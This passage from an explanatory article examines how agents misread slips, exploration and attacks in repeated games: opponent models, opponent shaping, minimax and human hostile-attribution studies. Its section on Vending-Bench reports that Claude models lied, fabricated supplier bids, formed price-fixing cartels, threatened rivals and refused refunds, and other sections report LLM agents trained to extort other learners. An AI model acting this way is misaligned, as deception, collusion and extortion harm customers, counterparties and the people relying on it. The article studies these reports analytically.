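The Reciprocator also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. Cooperation among the standard strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%, while the Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. These simulations measure which strategies spread, so they support the idea that reasoning about minds can give a net advantage, but they do not establish that human cooperation evolved this way.

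The shortcut about shared events fails when players see different things. In simulations where players met only once and judged each other by watching others' games, the Reciprocator withstood execution error rates above 20%. But selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5% of acts, because each observer then wrongly assumed that the others had seen what it saw. The same kind of misunderstanding kept Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players in conflict.

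### Defections disguised as accidents

A program that forgives accidents can be exploited by a player that imitates them. In the closing discussion of *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. They concede that the Derived Belief Strategy cannot distinguish these defections from noise.

Suppose a hypocrite intends to defect in 10% of the rounds that follow its partner's cooperation, and noise flips 10% of all its moves. It will defect in 18% of those rounds. The chance that it breaks a rule five times in a row is about 1 in 5,000, so the program's count will almost always return to zero before reaching the limit.

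A simple tally of defections would do better. In 200 such rounds, the hypocrite defects about 36 times, while an honest player would average 20 and would reach 36 in fewer than one game in 1,000. Au and Nau suggest replacing their count with a statistical test.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' tournament included a similar opponent, an extortion strategy that defects after 15% of rounds of mutual cooperation. The Reciprocator usually prevailed, but its hypothesis set contained every type of player in the tournament, and nobody tested it against a cheat missing from that set.

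More realistic settings would also offer more than two actions. Mahadew and Shock's agent compares every possible sequence of its own moves, so when it plans five rounds ahead, going from two actions to ten raises the number of sequences from 32 to 100,000. The Reciprocator can handle games with many actions, but it requires information about what each action is worth to every player.

The noise rate is harder to supply. If the trusting observer from the first section believed the rate was 1% when it was actually 10%, its estimate of the probability that a defecting partner had meant to cooperate would drop from 68% to 16%, and it would treat most accidents as attacks. Mahadew and Shock propose that a future agent learn the noise rate and the partner's intentions together. Such an agent would need independent evidence of how often moves go wrong, or it could mistake a hypocrite's defections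 for a higher noise rate.

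## Learning agents that mistake each other's learning for betrayal

The programs in the last section looked for slips, which happen at random and at a steady rate. A partner that is still learning behaves less regularly. It may cooperate for a long time, try something else for a while, and then return to cooperating or settle on something new. An opponent model that assumes a fixed strategy cannot describe this behavior well.

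### Six defections in ten rounds

Suppose B has cooperated in 90 of 100 rounds with A, then starts to explore and defects in six of the next ten. If A keeps a running average, its estimate of B's cooperation falls only from 90% to 85% (94 out of 110), so A hardly notices. If A uses a change detector, which compares recent moves with the old rate, it notices at once, because a player that defects 10% of the time has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of defecting six or more times in ten rounds. A then infers that B has a new policy of defecting 60% of the time, which looks hostile.

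Neither method can identify B as experimenting, although the moves fit that explanation well. The probability of exactly six defections is 21% if B is choosing by coin toss, 25% if it has a lasting policy of defecting 60% of the time, and 1% if it defects 90% of the time. These ten moves aren't enough to tell an experiment from a moderately hostile policy, but the next ten usually are, because experiments end. If B goes back to its old habits, it has a 93% chance of defecting at most twice in the next ten moves. If it keeps defecting 60% of the time, the chance is about 1%.

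While A waits, its moves affect what B learns. B is trying to find out which behavior earns the most, and with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, that depends on what A does.

| A's response | B's average if it cooperates steadily | B's average if it defects steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse every defection | 3 | 5 |
| Treat B as hostile from now on | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat B's last move | 3 | 1 |

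The first two responses both teach B to defect. The third teaches B to cooperate, provided B connects its defection with the punishment a round later. So a brief punishment can be a good response even when the defection was an experiment and not a betrayal. The mistake is to conclude that B has become an enemy and to keep punishing it forever.

### What each method assumes

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the underlying difficulty as a moving target, known technically as non-stationarity. Agent A learns the best response to agent B's behavior, but B is adapting too, so the best response keeps changing. The main ways of dealing with this rest on different assumptions and lead to different conclusions about B.

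| Method | Assumption about B | Conclusion from the six defections |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | One fixed mix of moves | B cooperates 85% of the time |
| Forgetting all but the last ten rounds | A policy that drifts | B cooperates 40% of the time |
| Stored opponent types | One of a known list, perhaps with switches | B is whichever type fits best |
| Change detection | Fixed policies with rare switches | B has switched to a hostile policy |
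| Modeling the learning rule | A learner whose rule A knows | B's policy may be moving, in a direction A can predict |

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, treats the frequencies of the other player's past moves as fixed probabilities. It would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, whether it cooperates depends on those frequencies.

A program with stored opponent types can respond quickly, but only to opponents its designer foresaw. In an example from Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, an agent prepared for tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and a bully responds poorly once the opponent adds a fourth strategy. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) keeps a running error for each known policy and leaves unforeseen policies to future work. The program in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018)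 can learn a new response when it meets an unfamiliar strategy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets an agent change its response a limited number of times within an episode, in case its teammate switches strategy. A partner that is still learning remains hard to put on any such list, because it passes through many policies before its final one.

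Change detectors work best when opponents rarely switch. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that detection became less accurate when the opponent switched quickly. The agent needed several episodes to judge its opponent, and by the time it had adjusted, the opponent might have changed again.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on a task in which one tells the other which landmark to approach. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, they changed either the landmarks' colors or the reward. A detector that monitored the raw rewards detected each change in only one of three runs. A detector that monitored smoothed rewards raised its first alarm an average of 52 episodes after the color change and 104 after the reward change.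 But it had already raised about 300 alarms before either change, or one every 67 episodes, so chance alone would have produced an alarm about as soon. A third detector, which monitored how much the smoothed rewards varied, took 250 to 260 episodes to raise an alarm. Its earlier alarms had been roughly 2,000 episodes apart, so it probably did respond to the change.

The two agents shared a reward and had no hostile motives. The early alarms came from ordinary fluctuations as both learned. An agent that treated each alarm as a betrayal would have had about 300 false reasons to retaliate.

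### Two learners and no fixed target

Many learning agents have no explicit opponent model. A naive learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its own reward if the other player's policy stayed the same. Suppose two naive learners start by choosing at random, which earns each an average of 2.25 points a round. Against a player that keeps choosing at random, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 1.5, so both learn to defect and end up with 1 point each.

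The same learner can do well against a fixed strategy and badly against another learner. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes a program that explored enough to learn to cooperate with a demanding variant of tit-for-tat. When it played a copy of itself, the games usually ended in mutual defection.

In a stag hunt, exploration alone can end cooperation between two agents, even though both score highest by cooperating. Suppose each agent gets 4 points if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. By the threshold rule given earlier, hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner does so at least 75% of the time. If A judges B by the last ten rounds, A will switch to hare when B has hunted hare in three of them. A partner that hunts hare in 10% of rounds just to explore will do so three or more times in 7% of ten-round stretches. Once A switches, B also has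 reason to hunt hare, because its partner no longer hunts stag often enough.

In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that accidental defections during exploration are statistically indistinguishable from a hostile change of policy and set off cascades of retaliation. In their analysis of the stag hunt, a partner's exploration wears down an agent's willingness to cooperate until it is close to a threshold below which ordinary learning doesn't restore it. In their formula, willingness falls only as far as the threshold, so a chance fluctuation would still have to push it below.

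Their remedy is to learn more slowly from an unpredictable partner. The agent multiplies each learning step by

1 / [1 + m·q(1 − q)]

where q is its estimate of the partner's probability of cooperating and m sets how cautious it is. With m = 4, the step shrinks to 74% of its normal size when q is 90%, and to 50% when q is 50%. It is back at 74% when q is 10%, so the agent still learns fairly quickly from a partner that is consistently hostile. Ganguly and colleagues report nearly 100% cooperation at noise levels where ordinary learners collapsed, along with failures when the partner's behavior was extremely unstable.

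Exploration can also help learners cooperate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection moves both players into a degraded environment where they earn nothing. With little exploration, learners that begin by defecting can get stuck in that environment. At intermediate rates, learners come to cooperate from any starting point. The environment punishes defection automatically in this game, so what a learner learns from trying a different action depends less on how its partner reacts.

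### Modeling how the other agent learns

An agent could instead treat its partner as a learner from the start. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that does this. Let a and b be the numbers that define the two policies, and V_A and V_B the players' expected rewards. A naive learner tries to increase V_A(a, b). A LOLA agent tries to increase

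V_A(a, b + Δb), with Δb = η·∂V_B(a, b)/∂b

where Δb is the step that B would take next if it were a naive learner, and η sets the size of that step. Since Δb depends on a, the agent can choose its policy partly for what it will teach B. This is called opponent shaping.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners, whose average reward shows that they almost always defected. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners would have.

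These agents could read each other's exact policies. LOLA does worse when it has to estimate the other agent's policy from behavior. In a game where taking a coin of the other player's color hurts that player, about 80% of the coins that agents took were their own color when they had full access to each other's policies. That share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate, not far above the 50% they would get by taking coins of either color indiscriminately.

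LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behavior as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. They usually cooperate anyway, so a wrong opponent model doesn't always lead to conflict. LOLA predicts only the direction in which B's policy will move, and doesn't classify individual moves as experiments or attacks.

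Recent methods need less information about the other agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that remember every round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed rules, without being told which kind it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they fell into mutual defection when they were told the opponent's identity or played only against other learners.

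Surprisingly, more information about the opponent made things worse. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that must work out who its opponent is learns to adapt during the game, which leaves it open to extortion. Another agent can adopt a strategy that makes cooperating the victim's best reply, even though the extorter takes the larger share. When two such extorters meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation. In separate tests, a new agent learned to extort a frozen adaptive one, and two extorters trained together became cooperative.

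### Excusing too much

An agent can also use shaping to exploit another learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that learning-aware agents trained against naive learners extorted them into unfair cooperation. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used training to discover a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only its own experience and payoffs. DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

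DUOS achieved this result through a sequence of changing policies, not through its final policy alone. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end, so the same rule can support either exploitation or cooperation. In the coin game, the discovered rule was almost the same as ordinary learning and did not shape the opponent.

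Language models are vulnerable too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play matrix games. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. A shaper, which updated its policy only after watching its opponent through several updates, earned 3.96 points per round while its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then withdrew its cooperation in stages, more slowly against opponents that had initially defected more. In a stag hunt, the same method raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. The models could output only the letter of a move, so they could not ask each other for an explanation.

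A gradual withdrawal like this would be easy to mistake for a partner's experiments, so an agent that excuses every defection as learning needs some limit. In the example at the start of this section, suppose B has permanently switched to defecting 60% of the time, whatever A does. If A cooperates for ten more rounds, it earns an average of 1.2 points a round instead of the 2.6 it would earn by defecting, a total loss of 14 points. But if B was only experimenting and A sets off permanent mutual defection, A earns 1 point a round instead of 2.7, and has lost more than 14 points by the ninth round. Ten rounds of patience are worth risking if the game has long to run and an experiment is a plausible explanation. The limit should cover the whole relationship, since an exploiter could otherwise behave well for a while and then defect again under the same excuse.

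Reciprocating gives an agent some protection without requiring it to judge the other agent's motives. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training made models from several families greedy. Models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment instead learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they were robust against agents trained to exploit them. However, Lee and colleagues excluded the original version of Advantage Alignment from their tournament because it failed their reproduction test.

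### How direct the evidence is

Most of these experiments measure failed cooperation, which is weak evidence that any agent believed it had been betrayed. Naive learners do not represent motives, and they would learn to defect even against an unconditional cooperator. The agents of Ganguly and colleagues estimate how often a partner cooperates but not why, so "paranoia" is the researchers' description of the behavior, not a belief the agents hold. Mahadew and Shock's agents come closer to believing they were betrayed, since they compute a probability of hostile intent and their wrong beliefs can reinforce each other, but their errors began with execution noise.

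Language models at least write down their reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tracked several families of ideas through 250 games, 50 against each of five opponents. The idea of being a victim appeared early in the model's reasoning and then faded. Punitive ideas had a detection rate of 59% even against a player that never defected, so talk of punishment does not show that a model thinks it has been wronged. The opponents that always cooperated or always defected had fixed strategies, so they could not have been experimenting. A more direct test of misattributed intent would pair a model with a learner, log the learner's exploratory moves, and count how often the model called them hostile.

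## Agents trained to expect the worst opponent

Working out whether a partner is slipping, experimenting or attacking can take many rounds. A designer can avoid the problem by building an agent that prepares for the most damaging thing the other agent could do, whatever its motive. The rule for this is minimax, another name for the maximin rule mentioned earlier, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, b) is the agent's payoff when it plays a and the other plays b, the agent picks the a that maximizes

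min_b u(a, b)

In the first-strike game, a minimax agent always strikes, even when the probability of an attack is zero. In that case it earns 1 when it could have earned 3. Two minimax agents strike each other in every round, so each sees the attack it prepared for and gets −2.

Minimax can lead an agent to attack in one game and yield in another, because the agent chooses the action with the least bad worst outcome. In the game of Chicken described earlier, the worst outcome is 3 points for swerving and 0 for driving on. A minimax agent therefore always swerves, and a rival that knows this can drive on every time.

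### Where the assumption is right

Minimax comes from zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and the other can keep it from exceeding. Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins a point if the sides match and loses one if they don't. A can guarantee an average of zero against any opponent by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. If A favors heads, B can learn to show tails and win more often than it loses.

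In a zero-sum game, minimax also assumes the correct motive, since an opponent that wants to win wants the worst outcome for A. That isn't true of the first-strike game. If A waits, a strike by B lowers A's score by 8 points and B's own by 2, so a B that strikes gives up points to harm A. A minimax agent treats its neighbor as if it had this unusual motive.

Michael Littman brought the rule into reinforcement learning in 1994 with a method called minimax-Q. The program learns a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of situation s, its own action a and the opponent's action o. It then values the situation as

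V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a)·Q(s, a, o)

where π(a) is the probability with which it plays a. Littman tested the method in a simple two-player soccer game on a grid. Against opponents trained specifically to beat them, ordinary learners won no games, while the minimax-Q learners won more than a third. The guarantee had a price, because one of the ordinary learners beat a hand-written opponent more often than either minimax-Q learner did.

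The program learns from observations what each pair of actions leads to, but not how often the opponent chooses each action. Once it has learned the payoffs of the first-strike game, 10,000 peaceful rounds would not change its decision to strike.

In Littman's friend-or-foe learning, from 2001, the designer labels every other agent a friend or a foe. The program uses minimax against a foe and assumes that a friend will help it reach its best outcome. In the first-strike game, it strikes if the other agent is labeled a foe and waits if it is labeled a friend. Because the program doesn't work out the labels itself, it raises a false alarm in every round if the designer labels a harmless neighbor a foe, and makes a miss in every round if the designer labels an attacker a friend.

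### An early test with friends and foes

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) asked how an agent could detect friendly and hostile intentions and adapt to them. Their agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the first room, a friend uses the agent's past choices to predict which box it will pick and puts the reward in that box. In the second, a foe puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to pick. In the third, the reward is placed at random.

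An agent does best with the friend by always choosing the same box, and with the foe by choosing unpredictably. An agent that mistook the friend for a foe would choose at random and find the reward about half the time instead of almost always.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs that were standard at the time. Both did well with the friend. One, A2C, learned to choose partly at random and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. The other, Rainbow, walked into a wall in the foe's room until a random exploratory move sent it left or right, which kept it unpredictable. This stopped working well when the training schedule cut exploratory moves to 1%.

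The researchers trained each program separately in each room, so it only had to learn which actions earned reward there, not whether it was facing a friend or a foe. The results are therefore more about how programs adapt to a fixed kind of opponent than about whether they can detect intent.

### Assuming that everyone else is colluding

In a game with three or more players, a program that plans ahead has to assume something about what each of the others wants. The natural assumption is that every player tries to maximize its own score. In 2000, Nathan Sturtevant and Richard Korf described an alternative they called "paranoid", which needs less computation. It treats all the other players as a single opponent whose only aim is to lower the program's score.

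Programs make this assumption to search faster. It turns the game into a two-player contest, so the program can use a standard shortcut to skip moves that cannot affect its decision. With three players, ten possible moves each turn and a search six moves deep, there are a million possible sequences, but in the best case the paranoid program has to examine only about 10,000. In Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, it examined about a third as many positions as Sturtevant and Korf's best method for self-interested players.

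A faster search can look further ahead, which may help a program more than an accurate model of the other players. But if B could win by attacking C, a paranoid program still plans for B to attack it instead, even though B would then lose. Its designers need not believe that the other players are colluding, and the program stores no evidence that they are, so an observer who inferred its beliefs from its defensive moves would misread it.

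### Training with an adversary

A designer can also train an agent against a hostile opponent. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues did this in 2017 with simulated walking robots. While one program learned to walk, a second learned to push the robot off balance, and its reward rose by as much as the first program's fell. The resulting walkers coped better with changes in weight and friction they had not met in training. Shihui Li and colleagues extended the idea to groups of agents in 2019. Each agent learned as if the others would shift their actions slightly in whatever direction hurt it most.

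Pinto's adversary can apply only limited force, and Li's can change the other agents' actions only slightly. Without a limit on force, a walker might learn that nothing it does helps. The robots also had nobody to attack, so their training could make them steadier but not teach them to strike first.

Training against hostile partners need not involve minimax. If a designer includes many cheats among the training partners, the learner may come to expect cheats at that rate. This is the base-rate error described earlier, and an agent can make it even when it weighs probabilities correctly.

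### Limiting both exploitation and suspicion

Several methods fall between trusting a model of the opponent completely and ignoring it. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed one for poker called restricted Nash response. The program assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. At w = 1 the program exploits the model fully, and at w = 0 it plays minimax. A program using this method could keep much of the profit from exploiting a weak opponent while becoming much harder for others to exploit.

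The same idea works in the first-strike game, if the free part of B always strikes. Suppose A's model says that B always waits. A's average payoffs are then

wait: 3w − 5(1 − w) = 8w − 5

strike: w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2

A should wait when w is above 0.6, because A is in effect giving an attack a probability of 1 − w, and the decision threshold is still 40%. If the model predicts that B strikes in 10% of rounds, w has to be above two-thirds.

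Choosing w is the hard part. In 2009, Johanson and Bowling proposed letting it grow with the amount of data used to build the model. Suppose w = n/(n + 10) after n observations of B waiting. If B keeps waiting even while A attacks it, A strikes for the first 16 rounds and waits from the 17th. A real neighbor would probably hit back long before then, and A would conclude that its caution was justified.

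Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later worked out how an agent can risk only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. With their method, A could wait from the second round on if B waited in the first, because A would be 3 points above its guaranteed −2 and waiting risks only 3. But A would still have struck a harmless neighbor once. These methods were designed for zero-sum games, where there is no goodwill to lose. An agent that might be facing a partner needs to start with some trust, or with a precaution that harms nobody.

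### Claude and the vending machines

A commercial version of this problem appeared in 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine test described at the start, now runs two later versions of it. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated business for a year, bargaining with suppliers by email. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can message and trade with one another.

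Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had received training "that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. Without it, the new model did not show the same misbehavior in Vending-Bench, but scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals.

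Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives a stronger account of the Arena. Claude models trained to resist adversarial agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, and these behaviors disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a less complete change. The table combines its findings with Anthropic's figures for Vending-Bench 2. "Effort" is how much the model reasons before acting.

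| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training in business skills and resisting adversaries | Included | Removed |
| Final balance at maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance at high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Money sent to fraudulent suppliers | Baseline | About 30 times as much |
| Deception or attempts to gain power over rivals | Found | None found |
| Price-fixing | Found | Found, but less often |

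Opus 4.8 also still made threats. After a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned in one message that the competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Andon Labs no longer found any lying, but the cartels and threats continued.

The cause is uncertain too. Anthropic removed the business training and the adversarial training together, and either could have taught a model to lie. A model rewarded for profit may learn to invent quotes from other suppliers because they bring prices down, even if it doesn't expect anyone to cheat it. Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Andon Labs found that at maximum effort it produced about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It may have made some of its bad deals because it forgot what it had learned about a supplier.

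Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that deceptive bargaining and attempts to control competitors returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. The return of the behavior would support Anthropic's explanation if the company had restored the old training; otherwise, something else can produce the same behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, so dishonesty and profit still went together.

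### Caution or preemption

Most of what Claude did is more simply explained by greed than by fear, in the terms used by Baliga and Sjöström. Preemption is a response to an expected attack, and customers who want refunds are no threat to a vending business. When Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, it wrote that it saw "an opportunity to profit". These results are therefore weak evidence that training an agent to expect the worst makes it attack first.

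The cartels are evidence that the agents did not assume the worst of each other. A company that agrees to keep its prices high loses customers if its partner secretly undercuts it, so an agent that expected the worst of everyone would never propose such a deal. Fear may still have played some part. Fable 5 considered one price-fixing offer because it and a rival were both "getting squeezed by penny wars", but it responded by seeking an ally.

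There is better evidence that the training increased caution. Opus 4.8, which was trained without it, lost far more money to fraud than Opus 4.7, as one would expect if the training had made Opus 4.7 more suspicious of suppliers. But neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports how often each model turned away honest suppliers, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.7 was better at recognizing fraud or just quicker to suspect it.

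In theory, whether worst-case planning leads to preemption depends on the agent's other options. Suppose that in the first-strike game, A can also give up some of its payoff to protect itself without harming B.

| A's action | If B waits | If B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −5 |
| Strike | 1 | −2 |
| Use a weak guard | 2 | −3 |
| Use a strong guard | 2 | −1 |

If only the weak guard is available, a minimax agent still strikes, because the worst outcome of striking is −2 and the worst outcome of guarding is −3. An agent that weighs probabilities would use the weak guard if the chance of attack was between a third and a half, and would wait if it was lower. If the strong guard is available, the minimax agent uses it and does not strike B.

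An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training four versions of a model, with neither, one or both kinds of training, and pairing each with both honest and dishonest partners. If adversarial training produces only caution, the models that received it should ask for references or place small trial orders. If it produces preemption, they should sabotage honest partners even when those precautions are easy and effective.

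## Experiments on people who see hostility in accidents

A program can come to expect attacks because of the partners it trained with, and a person can come to expect them because of past experience. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Dodge (2024) recalls tapping a 12-year-old psychiatric patient on the shoulder from behind to greet him in the 1970s. The boy spun around and punched Dodge in the gut, then saw who it was, pulled back his fist and explained, "You can't be too careful around here."

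The psychologist Dodge first suspected that aggressive children could not see things from another child's position. In a randomized trial, Dodge used video cameras to show aggressive 12-year-old boys what other children see during an encounter, but the training had no effect on their behavior. Dodge later concluded that such children are good at detecting hostility, often from very little evidence, and have trouble believing that someone meant no harm. Psychologists call this tendency hostile attribution bias and have studied it for more than 40 years.

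### The spoiled puzzle

Dodge published the best-known experiment in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980). A boy worked on a puzzle, competing for a prize against an unseen boy next door. During a break, he heard a recording over an intercom of what seemed to be his rival coming in and looking at his puzzle. Every version ended with a crash. In the hostile version, the rival announced that he would mess the puzzle up. In the benign version, he tried to add a piece and was dismayed when he dropped the puzzle. In the ambiguous version, he only remarked on how much the boy had done. The experimenter then left the boy alone with what was supposedly the rival's puzzle and secretly filmed him.

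| Rival's apparent intent | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Other boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 7% |
| Benign | 0% | 0% |

The damage was the same in every version, so the large difference between the top and bottom rows must come from what the boys believed about intent. Neither group retaliated against an obvious accident.

Dodge says that in the ambiguous version the aggressive boys responded as if the rival had been hostile. That is too strong, since they retaliated less than half as often as they did against a rival who announced his hostility. If boys retaliate only when they think the damage was deliberate, and then at the rates in the top row, about 43% of the aggressive boys and 17% of the others took the ambiguous crash for sabotage. The percentages also fit groups of 15 boys. If that was the group size, the middle row compares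 three boys who retaliated with one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 30% of the time.

Dodge also told boys stories in which another child did something ambiguous, such as spilling milk on them. Aggressive boys called the act hostile 25% of the time, compared with 17% for other boys. Boys said they would retaliate in 60% of the cases where they thought the act was hostile and 26% of the cases where they thought it was an accident.

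### Twelve communities and 111 studies

*Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (Dodge, Malone and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,299 children from 12 communities in nine countries, starting at about age eight. In the third year, each child heard ten stories, such as one in which another child bumps them into a puddle while they are wearing new shoes. The children said whether the other child did it by accident or on purpose, and chose how they would respond.

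The children answered "on purpose" 38.5% of the time. They chose an aggressive response in 19.6% of cases when they thought the act was deliberate and 3.7% when they thought it was an accident, so most hostile judgments were still followed by a peaceful response. By these percentages, a hostile judgment multiplies the odds of aggression by about six. In the researchers' statistical model, which compares each child's answers across stories, the figure is only 1.46. Much of the raw difference probably reflects differences between children, since those who often see hostility also tend to choose aggression more often.

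The share of hostile judgments ranged from 17% in Jinan, China, to 54% in Zarqa, Jordan. Communities where children saw more hostility tended to have more aggressive children, but there were clear exceptions. Children in Manila made the second-fewest hostile judgments, yet they and their mothers reported high levels of aggression. Children in Kisumu, Kenya, made about the average number of hostile judgments but chose aggressive responses most often, 28% of the time.

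These stories have no right answer, so the study measures how much children differ, not how often they are wrong. Two children may disagree without either reasoning badly, because deliberate bumps are common in one child's playground and rare in the other's. Dodge and colleagues suggest that hostile expectations may develop in response to real threats. A child who carries those expectations into a safer place has the wrong prior there, like a detector trained on too many attackers.

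*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 111 studies with 29,272 participants. The overall link between the bias and aggression was a Cohen's d of 0.33, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. With a d of that size, a randomly picked aggressive child would show more of the bias than a randomly picked nonaggressive child about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. The strength of the link varied widely between studies.

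| Studies | Number of studies | d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | 0.33 |
| Live provocation by a real child | 2 | 1.33 |
| Stories that the child reads | 17 | 0.44 |
| Stories on video | 19 | 0.23 |
| Children referred to clinics for aggression | 14 | 0.48 |
| Children both aggressive and rejected by their peers | 15 | 0.61 |
| Aggressive children, whether or not their peers rejected them | 97 | 0.30 |

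Verhoef and colleagues conclude that the link is stronger when a situation engages children's emotions. Dodge and Somberg (1987), in *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*, also found that the bias grew when boys felt threatened. However, the figure for live provocation comes from only 57 children. Written stories also produced a larger effect than videos, though reading about a shove seems unlikely to be more upsetting than watching one. Whether the other child was a stranger, a classmate or an enemy made no clear difference.

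### From a shove to a response

Judging that someone meant harm is only one part of what leads a child to hit them. In 1994, Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge described six steps, which they called social information processing. A child whose lap is suddenly covered in milk first takes in some of the cues, such as the other child's face. The child then interprets the cues, which includes judging what the other child intended, and settles on a goal, such as getting even or staying friends. Next the child thinks of possible responses, weighs them and picks one, and then carries it out.

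The process can go wrong at any step. A child who never looks at the other's startled face misses the best evidence of an accident before trying to interpret the act. The fifth step explains why some children who see hostility don't retaliate. Dodge describes studies in which depressed children judged ambiguous acts to be hostile, much as aggressive children did, but thought hitting back was a bad idea and preferred to withdraw. Conversely, a bully may take another child's lunch money without believing that anyone meant harm.

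Dodge and a colleague tested this last distinction by filming boys in playgroups for 45 minutes a day over five days. Boys with a stronger hostile bias reacted angrily to others somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.20) but did not bully noticeably more (0.05). But across studies, Verhoef and colleagues found that the bias was linked about as strongly to aggression in general as to angry reactions alone.

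Memory makes these errors harder to correct. According to Dodge, people store a short, interpreted story of an encounter and use it to understand the next one. A child who remembers "he shoved me" has kept the conclusion but little of the evidence for it. If the child then hits back, the other child may become hostile, which would make the next judgment of hostility correct.

### Does the bias cause the aggression?

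The puzzle experiment shows that beliefs about intent affect retaliation, because Dodge chose at random what each boy would hear. It does not show that a lasting bias makes a child aggressive. Aggressive children make enemies, and they may expect hostility because they meet more of it.

The twelve-community study found some evidence that hostile judgments and aggression influence each other. Children who made more hostile judgments later rated themselves as more aggressive, even after the researchers controlled for earlier aggression. Mothers' ratings of their children's aggression showed no clear effect. Earlier aggression also predicted later hostile judgments.

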